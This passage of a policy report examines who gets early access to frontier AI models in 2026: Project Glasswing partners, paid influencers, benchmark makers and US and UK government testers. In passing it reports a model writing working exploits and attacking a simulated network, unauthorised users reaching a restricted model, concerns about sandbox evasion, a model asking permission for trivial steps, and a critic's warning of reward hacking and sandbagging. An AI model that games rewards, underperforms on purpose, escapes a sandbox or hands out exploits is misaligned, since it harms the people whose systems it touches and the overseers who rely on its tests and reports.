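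Mosk tested the effects using public records of disclosed flaws. He compared 13 Glasswing firms, including Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology companies that could not get the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4%.

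The number of exploited flaws did not change, though. The share fell because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. This fits the head-start argument, since a flaw fixed before any attacker finds it can do no harm, but it does not show that attacks decreased. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic picked the firms and Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules, although Mosk found no sign that their disclosure practices had changed around the launch.

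Fixing the flaws in open-source software went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 1,596 flaws of all kinds had been disclosed and 97 fixed. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were still well within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. But a head start helps maintainers only if they have time to use it, and volunteers have far less time than Microsoft's security team.

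It is also unclear how long the head start lasted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5, already on sale, was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs. The US government's CAISI found a wider gap in a test of developing exploits, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. The public version of GPT-5.5 also refuses many such requests, so attackers could not freely use all of its abilities. A small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum also gained access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

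### The commercial case

The launch partners were attractive customers, and several had other business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are investors in the company. They and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services, where participants could pay for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had also made deals to supply Anthropic with more computing capacity. Any sensible list of companies whose software the world depends on would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they were reasonable choices for a security project. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to pick the same partners.

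Free credits also get a company's engineers used to a product the company will later have to pay for. By August, Anthropic was turning the restricted model into products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into the tools they sell, and that Anthropic's own code scanner, Claude Security, would run on it at normal prices. The safety argument is that a hospital can receive a patch without being able to ask the model for an exploit. This arrangement also lets Anthropic earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly. Axios called selective access "the best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both considering selling shares to the public.

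Bloomberg's *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* (2026) reports that security chiefs at companies outside the programme were experimenting with AI agents and open-source models to avoid falling behind. Being left out directly disadvantages a firm that sells security products, because a competitor such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks could work with a better model for months.

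Bug bounty hunters also faced new competition. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers shifted their work rather than leaving the market. That may have helped some of the companies Anthropic left out, since more people were now searching their software for flaws.

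The launch also brought Anthropic publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the announcement "a marketing post". The security company Aisle found that smaller, cheaper models could detect some of the same flaws. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, had some sympathy for people who regard warnings about a model's dangers as scare-mongering for marketing. He noted that the model Anthropic had thought too dangerous for the public was on sale with safeguards two months later.

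Anthropic responds to that last point by saying its safeguards had improved. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was due to the company "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". This is plausible, because the version Anthropic released in June blocked much of what had worried the company in April.

The charge of hype is only partly right. Schneier himself thought the danger was real, and noted that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. Mythos Preview was far ahead at the second task. In one test on Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. UK AISI, which has no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a network that nobody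 was actively defending. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

A more lasting objection is that Anthropic decides who gets access. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie accepted that giving the big software vendors early access was sensible, but objected to a private company making "unilateral decisions about which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". They wanted access for academics and for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems, where 50 large organisations lack the necessary knowledge. The June expansion and the October application process partly addressed this, but Anthropic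 still makes the selection, with the US government involved at the top tier.

### Praise in the launch post

Customers who get a model early often praise it in the announcement. Anthropic's April announcement introduces a section of partners' comments with the words "This is what they've found".

OpenAI's May announcement quotes executives from Cisco, Intel and the security companies SentinelOne and Snyk. Snyk's chief innovation officer calls the partnership "a strategic necessity". SentinelOne's chief AI officer says GPT-5.5 helps analysts focus on what matters. The Intel executive says the company "looks forward to partnering with OpenAI", which does not establish that Intel had used the model. None of the four gives a figure or mentions a fault in the model.

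Praise is expected in a launch post, because a company that tried the model and found it disappointing would not be included. The executives also had their own reasons to want their names there. Cisco, for example, was a Glasswing partner in April and was praising OpenAI's model in May. Such statements are useful to other buyers because they show that large companies want the model, but they are poor evidence that it is safe.

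### Flaws in the software and flaws in the model

Glasswing's results describe flaws in the software that the model examined, though they are easily mistaken for the results of safety testing. The 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview, for example, were in Firefox. Safety testing looks for flaws in the model itself, such as concealing what it has done, attacking a system it has no permission to touch, or writing an exploit for a criminal who claims to be a security engineer. The partners could find thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems without learning whether the model did any of these things.

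Anthropic expected partners to use the model for jobs such as scanning code and testing their own defences. Partners were to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned and the flaws fixed. It did not publicly ask partners to test the model's safeguards, record its misbehaviour or advise on whether it was ready for release. The private contracts may have required more, and engineers who use a model every day will notice some of its faults and probably mention them.

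The rules on sharing findings also concerned software flaws. At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, amid pressure from critics including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them. It said it had changed the terms to let key information spread more widely.

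Most testing of the model itself happened outside the partner programme. Anthropic's May update reports evidence from external testers, such as UK AISI and the security firm XBOW, separately from the partners' results. Even those tests mainly measured the model's hacking ability. In June, Anthropic said it would prioritise "safety testers", among other groups, in future expansions of Glasswing. It had also planned to develop its new safeguards on an Opus model that was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, so the partners were not the main testers of those safeguards either. According to Penn, Anthropic tested Fable 5 internally and had outsiders attack it before release.

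OpenAI came a little closer to asking its partners about the model. It said it wanted to learn from their feedback where it needed tighter evaluation, verification or safeguards. A security firm could provide such feedback if it discovered prompts that get GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack a stranger's server. In its announcement, OpenAI reports no such finding and does not say what would happen to the preview if a partner made one.

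## What do influencers, reviewers and benchmark makers get, and what is expected of them?

Developers often decide which outsiders can publish reviews, videos and benchmark scores on the day a model is announced, by giving some people the model early. Because outsiders produce this material, it seems more independent than customer testimonials, which readers know to discount because they appear in the developer's own announcement.

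### Reviews under embargo

Before a launch, a developer typically gives the model under embargo to some writers, programmers and video makers with large audiences. They try it on their own work and publish when the embargo ends.

In August 2025, Simon Willison described how OpenAI had invited him and four other developers to its offices to try GPT-5 before its release. They signed a confidentiality agreement and a video release, then were paid to spend a couple of hours using the model while a professional crew filmed them. Willison kept his access for about two weeks and published his own review on launch day. He was therefore both a paid participant in OpenAI's video and an independent reviewer on his blog, where he disclosed the payment.

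Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reviewed GPT-6 Astra the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. The newsletter's writers had early access and had used more than 20 billion tokens. Even at a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $20,000, so free access can be a substantial gift.

Latent Space reported in a news round-up that people were frustrated that many influencers had early access to Astra while paying customers did not. Willison (2026) didn't have access either and told readers on 3 September that he would write more once he could use the model, so an invitation to one launch evidently doesn't guarantee an invitation to the next.

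### Paid promotion, free access and journalism

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, explain when people who recommend a product must disclose a "material connection" to the seller. A material connection is one that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the recommendation.

A creator whom OpenAI pays to promote ChatGPT must say so clearly and may not hide the disclosure among hashtags or behind a "more" button, according to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026).

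Free access can also count as a material connection, even if the company asks for nothing in return. The guides list early access to a product as a possible example. A YouTuber who recommends a model after two weeks of free early use should therefore generally mention the arrangement, even if the company didn't pay them.

The FTC treats conventional journalism differently. Readers of a newspaper's film review probably assume that the critic didn't buy a ticket, so the critic usually needn't mention it, but readers of a personal blog may not assume this. News organisations may have stricter rules of their own about gifts and travel.

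These rules cover the reviewer's relationship with the company. They don't require reviewers to say how long they tested the model, which version they used or who was refused access.

### Instagram posts and a summer camp

Google and Microsoft were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Some creators turned the deals down.

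OpenAI's sponsored posts have become more common. The number of Instagram posts with a ChatGPT partner hashtag rose from 61 in June 2026 to 122 in July and 141 in August, according to figures from the analytics firm HypeAuditor, reported by Business Insider and cited by 24matins. The count excludes sponsored posts without the hashtag and doesn't show what OpenAI paid. Many of the creators cover subjects like fitness, travel and parenting. One told Business Insider that her audience already used ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI's aim is more to keep people from choosing a competitor than to introduce them to AI.

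The rest of the industry is also spending more on influencers. Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands*, based on the company's data on business spending, puts influencers' share of marketing budgets at 2.4% for AI and software companies and about 1.5% for all businesses. The share for all businesses was around 0.4% in 2023.

In early August 2026, OpenAI took a group of creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley where rooms can cost more than $2,000 a night. The guests had lessons on OpenAI's tools and a session with a beekeeper, and they took home branded bags and jars of honey, according to The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*. One commentator estimated the cost at $10,000 a head. OpenAI said it wanted to give creators hands-on experience with its new ChatGPT Work tools, and called such events standard industry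 practice (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*).

OpenAI did not tell Business Insider whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel and lodging, or required them to post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026). Under the FTC's guides, a free stay at a luxury resort would be a material connection even if the guests were neither paid nor required to post.

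The trip drew heavy criticism online, mostly over data centres' use of energy and water and the jobs that AI might replace. TechCrunch reported that at least one creator appeared to have taken down a video about it. Anthropic has also courted influencers with a dinner, and Microsoft with a Super Bowl trip, but neither event caused as much anger.

The lessons in using ChatGPT Work came after its launch, so they were not pre-release access and could not have helped find faults before release. They could help OpenAI sell the product and might teach people to use it well.

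### When the reviewers don't like it

Reviewers do not seem to have to praise a model in exchange for early access. OpenAI let several well-known commentators try its two new models, Astra and Sol, before the launch of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. Many published harsh reviews that day, according to *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* (Wright, 2026).

The investor Matt Shumer called the models "essentially unusable" and complained that they kept asking permission for trivial steps such as downloading a file. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who disclosed that he had used Astra before launch, found it frustrating but was impressed by a space-elevator simulation it built. Dan Shipper, whose company had also tested the model early, found it disappointing compared with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The developer McKay Wrigley joked that Astra was a good advertisement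 for Anthropic's share sale, though it is unclear whether he had early access.

Theo Browne, another early tester and one of the five developers in OpenAI's GPT-5 video, called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever. He also praised it for catching problems that other models miss and for its skill at using a computer, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

Thibault Sottiaux, a product lead at OpenAI, replied that the company had given the influencers access "a while ago" and had made many changes in the last three or four days. He was fairly sure that nobody had retested the models since. Shipper answered that his company was still testing during those days, that he could find no message from OpenAI about the changes, and that his team would have started again if it had known. If Sottiaux is right, some of the reviews described a model that the public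 never got, a problem that would affect favourable reviews as much as critical ones.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI didn't make these reviewers promise praise, or at least didn't enforce such a promise. It is weaker evidence against subtler pressure, because several of the reviewers have hundreds of thousands of followers, who presumably value their candour, and can probably do without the next invitation. Someone with a small channel that depends on launch-day videos has more to lose. A better test would be whether OpenAI gives its harshest critics the next model as early as everyone else.

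### The artists who leaked Sora

Artists who had early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora said the company was using them for publicity. On 26 November 2024, a group calling itself "Sora PR Puppets" put a tool on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model. OpenAI cut off access about three hours later.

In an open letter, the group said OpenAI had promised to treat them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners. They believed its real aim was "art washing", or using artists to persuade the public that Sora was good for art. They wrote that hundreds of artists were giving feedback and finding bugs for free, while a few would win a screening of their films and a small payment. They said OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They did not object to AI as an artistic tool.

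OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and artists did not have to give feedback or use Sora. It said hundreds of them had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritise, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. It released Sora to the public on 9 December, 13 days after the leak.

Both accounts may be accurate, since an artist could be free to leave the programme but unable to show anyone a bad result while taking part. If OpenAI did approve every video, the public saw a selection of Sora's best results, however honest each artist was. The GPT-6.2 reviewers had much more freedom, at least from launch day.

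### Many private tries, one public score

Developers also promote new models with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A high score works much like a good review, and buyers may trust it more because it's a number.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential rankings, in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names, which gives them feedback from real users and lets visitors try the models early.

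In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer and tightened its own rules.

Later that month Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They looked for unreleased models by repeatedly asking anonymous ones who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts may not be exact. A developer could test many variants privately and publish only the best one's score.

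Some of the increase from this practice is luck. Suppose a developer enters several variants that are all exactly as good as their opponents, and each is judged in 100 votes. A variant will win 50 votes on average, but by chance one may win 46 and another 55. If the developer tests only one variant, the expected score is 50. If it tests 10 and publishes the best score, the expected score is about 58, and with 27 it is about 60.

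More votes reduce the effect. With 3,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 equally good variants would win about 52% of its votes on average. In the Arena's rating system, that would place it about 14 points above an equally good opponent, while a 60% win rate would place it about 70 points above. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the Arena and got scores 17 points apart.

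The paper's simulation showed a much larger gain, roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants. LMArena called the simulation flawed because it treated real differences in quality as luck. If a developer tests 10 different variants and releases the one people like best, the released model really is better at pleasing Arena visitors. LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many private variants as it had capacity to test, so a company that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly. It rejected a proposal to publish the scores of unreleased models because the public couldn't try them.

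LMArena's objection to the simulation is reasonable, but the bias remains. Some of the winning variant's lead will still be due to luck, and that part will shrink only as the released model collects new votes. Readers also can't judge how much to discount a score without knowing how many variants the developer tried. A variant that wins votes with long, flattering answers may be no better at anything else. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it competes in the Arena, and LMArena had one because it relies on developers to supply their models.

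Singh and colleagues also found that the big developers received far more data from the Arena. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% went to 83 models with downloadable weights combined. In one experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test. The test used fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the Arena itself could be quite different.

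### Who owned the FrontierMath problems?

Benchmark makers may also depend on a developer for money. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25%.

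Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone who had worked on the project wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

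Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. To check OpenAI's scores, Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions the company would not get. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

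When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's higher December score does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch tested a different version of the model on a different selection of problems, and OpenAI had probably given the model more computing power in December. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch's result.

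For about six weeks, the public had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. When the o3 score came out, most readers still didn't know that the company had most of the solutions. A journalist who reported the score as an independent result would have been wrong through no fault of their own. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers.

### Could any of them report a safety fault?

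Early reviewers use a model for days on messy real projects, so they may notice faults that a short automated test would miss. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of the model ending tasks too soon. Stopping early is an annoyance when the model is writing an essay, but during a security check it could leave a system exposed.

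Reviewers mostly judge whether a model is good to use, which can conflict with safety. Shumer complained mainly that GPT-6.2 asked for permission too often. He was probably right that asking before every download is pointless, but a developer that responds by making the model ask less often also removes some chances for a user to stop a harmful action. A safety evaluator would want to know which requests the developer had removed.

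An ordinary embargo also covers bad news, so a reviewer who saw a model delete files without permission a week before launch could tell the developer but could not warn the public until release. Reviewers normally get the model with its safeguards on and have no particular duty to look for dangers. If the developer changes the model without telling them, as Shipper says happened with GPT-6.2, they can't check whether a fault is still there.

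The Sora artists came closer to being safety testers, since by their account OpenAI had promised to treat them as red teamers. They could have noticed, for instance, that Sora would make a convincing fake of a real person. But if OpenAI had to approve every video, they couldn't have shown the fake to the public without the company's permission.

Benchmark makers can measure how capable a model is, which helps people judge what it might do if misused. FrontierMath, for example, can show a jump in mathematical ability but not whether the model deceives its users. Arena visitors see two answers and pick one, so they usually miss problems that would appear only after hours of work.

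Mowshowitz (2026) raised some of the more serious concerns about GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He warned of reward hacking, where a model pursues a high grade instead of what the user wanted, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms. He thought Astra seemed "pretty misaligned". He published this on 27 November, ten days after OpenAI released the model to the public.

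## What access do governments have, and what do they decide?

Government testers get versions of a model that no reviewer or influencer does, sometimes with the safeguards removed. The United States and Britain test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers, while the European Union also has legal powers. In 2026 the White House also began to influence which other organisations could use a model before the public could.

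### The US agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not announce how early the institute would get a model, or what would happen if it found a danger.

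The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to follow the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The two announcements cover five developers, which do not include Meta.

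The purpose of the agreements had narrowed by 2026. In 2024, NIST spoke of safety research "across a range of risk areas". Two years later, it wanted the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and how the US compares with its competitors. An agency could gain that understanding without making any model safer.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

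CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not name the models or say how many evaluations were done before release. It also did not define an evaluation, so a two-day check and a two-month study could each count as one.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can then measure what the model itself can do, as could the invited groups that tested GPT-5 without its safeguards.

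The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A tester has to compare a model's advice on a nuclear weapon with information the government keeps secret to judge whether the advice is correct. Even the list of test questions could help an enemy. So a university team or private evaluator usually can't do this work, however skilled it is. CAISI can also draw on specialists from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

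National security covers only part of what can go wrong with a model. In its May announcement, NIST did not mention biased decisions, invasions of privacy, bad medical advice or harm to children. A model could do well on CAISI's tests and still have serious faults in all these areas. CAISI may have looked at some of them anyway, but the public has no way of knowing.

It is also unclear how thoroughly CAISI tests whether a model will act against its operators' wishes. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing. They wanted federal agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and sandbox evasion, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment for running a program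 safely, and a model that escapes one can affect real systems.

Few of CAISI's results reach the public. One exception is its comparison of how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 develop exploits. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed report on how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous. CAISI could still publish which models it tested, for how long and in what subjects, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

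### A framework that few people have read

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that added a second route for government access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. Officials were to set the threshold using classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

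The framework was to let developers ask the government whether a model under development was covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited preview, and possibly long before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The order leaves open what happens when a developer skips the preview and releases a model straight to the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman considers the cut a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation (*Trump administration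 issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is one of several officials to be consulted. So CAISI, which has the most experience of testing unreleased models for the US government, has no guaranteed role, although the NSA could still ask for its help.

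The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline for finalising voluntary tests of AI models. The tests assess a model's offensive hacking abilities before its public release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The announcement came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies.

The White House would not disclose the contents of its AI framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework itself is not classified, though its benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

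Later in August the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies that included few smaller or open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, called for its publication. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Not knowing the rules makes it hard for small developers to plan releases.

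The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, as Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration does not appear to have published the text since.

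There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But these reasons don't justify keeping the rest of the process secret, because the White House could publish how developers submit a model, how long officials may keep it and how they help choose the partners, without revealing any test questions.

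### Choosing the early customers

The White House was deciding who could use new models before the framework existed. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its vetted partners in early June 2026, but could no longer offer it after the directive of 12 June. Anthropic described the restrictions as export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, but American customers lost access too.

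On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The approval ended a two-week suspension, but only for "a set of US organizations". Glasswing had just expanded to more than 15 countries, so some of its members evidently had to wait longer.

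The two cases differ in law because Anthropic faced a government directive, while OpenAI received a request it could in principle have refused. The order of 2 June states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of releases. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose a model for two weeks. A White House request is hard to refuse in those circumstances, so calling the arrangement voluntary is somewhat misleading.

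Afterwards, at the start of July, the government was discussing general voluntary standards with AI companies, including benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026).

Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to ChinaTechNews' copy of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

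That denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it restored Mythos 5 "following the US government’s approval". The official may have meant that lifting an export control is different from approving a release, but the effect is the same for a customer waiting for the model. But "dictating" seems too strong a word for the arrangement since October, under which Anthropic runs its own application process and reviews applications with the government only for the top tier.

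Government involvement could improve the choice of partners. Developers have commercial reasons to favour large customers, whereas the June order directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which developers would probably not prioritise as customers. Officials also have intelligence about which systems foreign hackers are attacking. They can coordinate repairs through a clearinghouse, launched in July, that is meant to check reported software flaws and get patches to the organisations that need them.

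Officials could favour companies for political reasons, or choose badly, and nobody would be able to tell, because the administration has not published its criteria for choosing partners or a list of those it accepted and rejected. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a rejected hospital or security firm could not use it to challenge the decision. Companies lobbied Anthropic for a place in Glasswing in the spring, and they now have a reason to lobby the White House as well.

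### The hold on British testing

UK AISI usually tests major models before their release. In September 2026 the White House interrupted this arrangement.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Bloomberg later reported that Anthropic hadn't shared its Mythos model either. That model must have been a later version than Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had tested in the spring.

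As far as the reports show, the new models therefore went on sale without the usual British test. Neither company answered Kelly's questions or publicly explained why it went along with the request. UK AISI could still test the models after launch, like any other customer.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Washington also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters story.

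The security argument has some merit for a model like Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. Every extra group with access adds to the risk of a leak, and a US agency might reasonably want to repair its own systems first. The argument is much weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. The companies were about to sell these to the public, so keeping them from a friendly government's testers for a few more days would have done little to protect American networks. A version without safeguards would be more sensitive, but the companies could have withheld it and sent the ordinary one.

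The official described an order in which the US tests first and its partners test afterwards. If US officials take most of the time between the end of training and the launch, and the developer doesn't delay the launch, the British testers can miss pre-release testing altogether and get access only when the public does.

The hold was also a change from 2024, when the American institute planned to work closely with the British one on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams with different methods can find different faults. The hold also removed a tester that might have shared some findings with the public at a time when CAISI was publishing very little.

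The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

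Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute would keep its access. According to the Telegraph, he had lobbied for the change. He credited close work with the US and a recent summit that King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives.

The British government wanted access mainly for its own defence. Narayan hoped to make Britain one of the hardest countries to attack with AI, and said that two pilot projects had used advanced models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Britain has the same reason as Washington to want new models early, which is to repair its systems before attackers reach them.

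Narayan was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest models, but did not promise that this would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). According to Bloomberg, UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models. It still lost early access to several of them because of a request from another government.

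### How independent is a government tester?

CAISI does not sell AI products, and a developer cannot threaten its income as it could a small private evaluator's. Hardly any other tester has comparable access to secrets and specialists. If CAISI told a developer that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have strong reasons to listen, especially after the events of June.

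The centre is less independent of the rest of the government. Around November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's CAISSI page, its mission is to be the industry's main point of contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. The same small staff now has two different jobs, harnessing the technology and looking for reasons to delay it.

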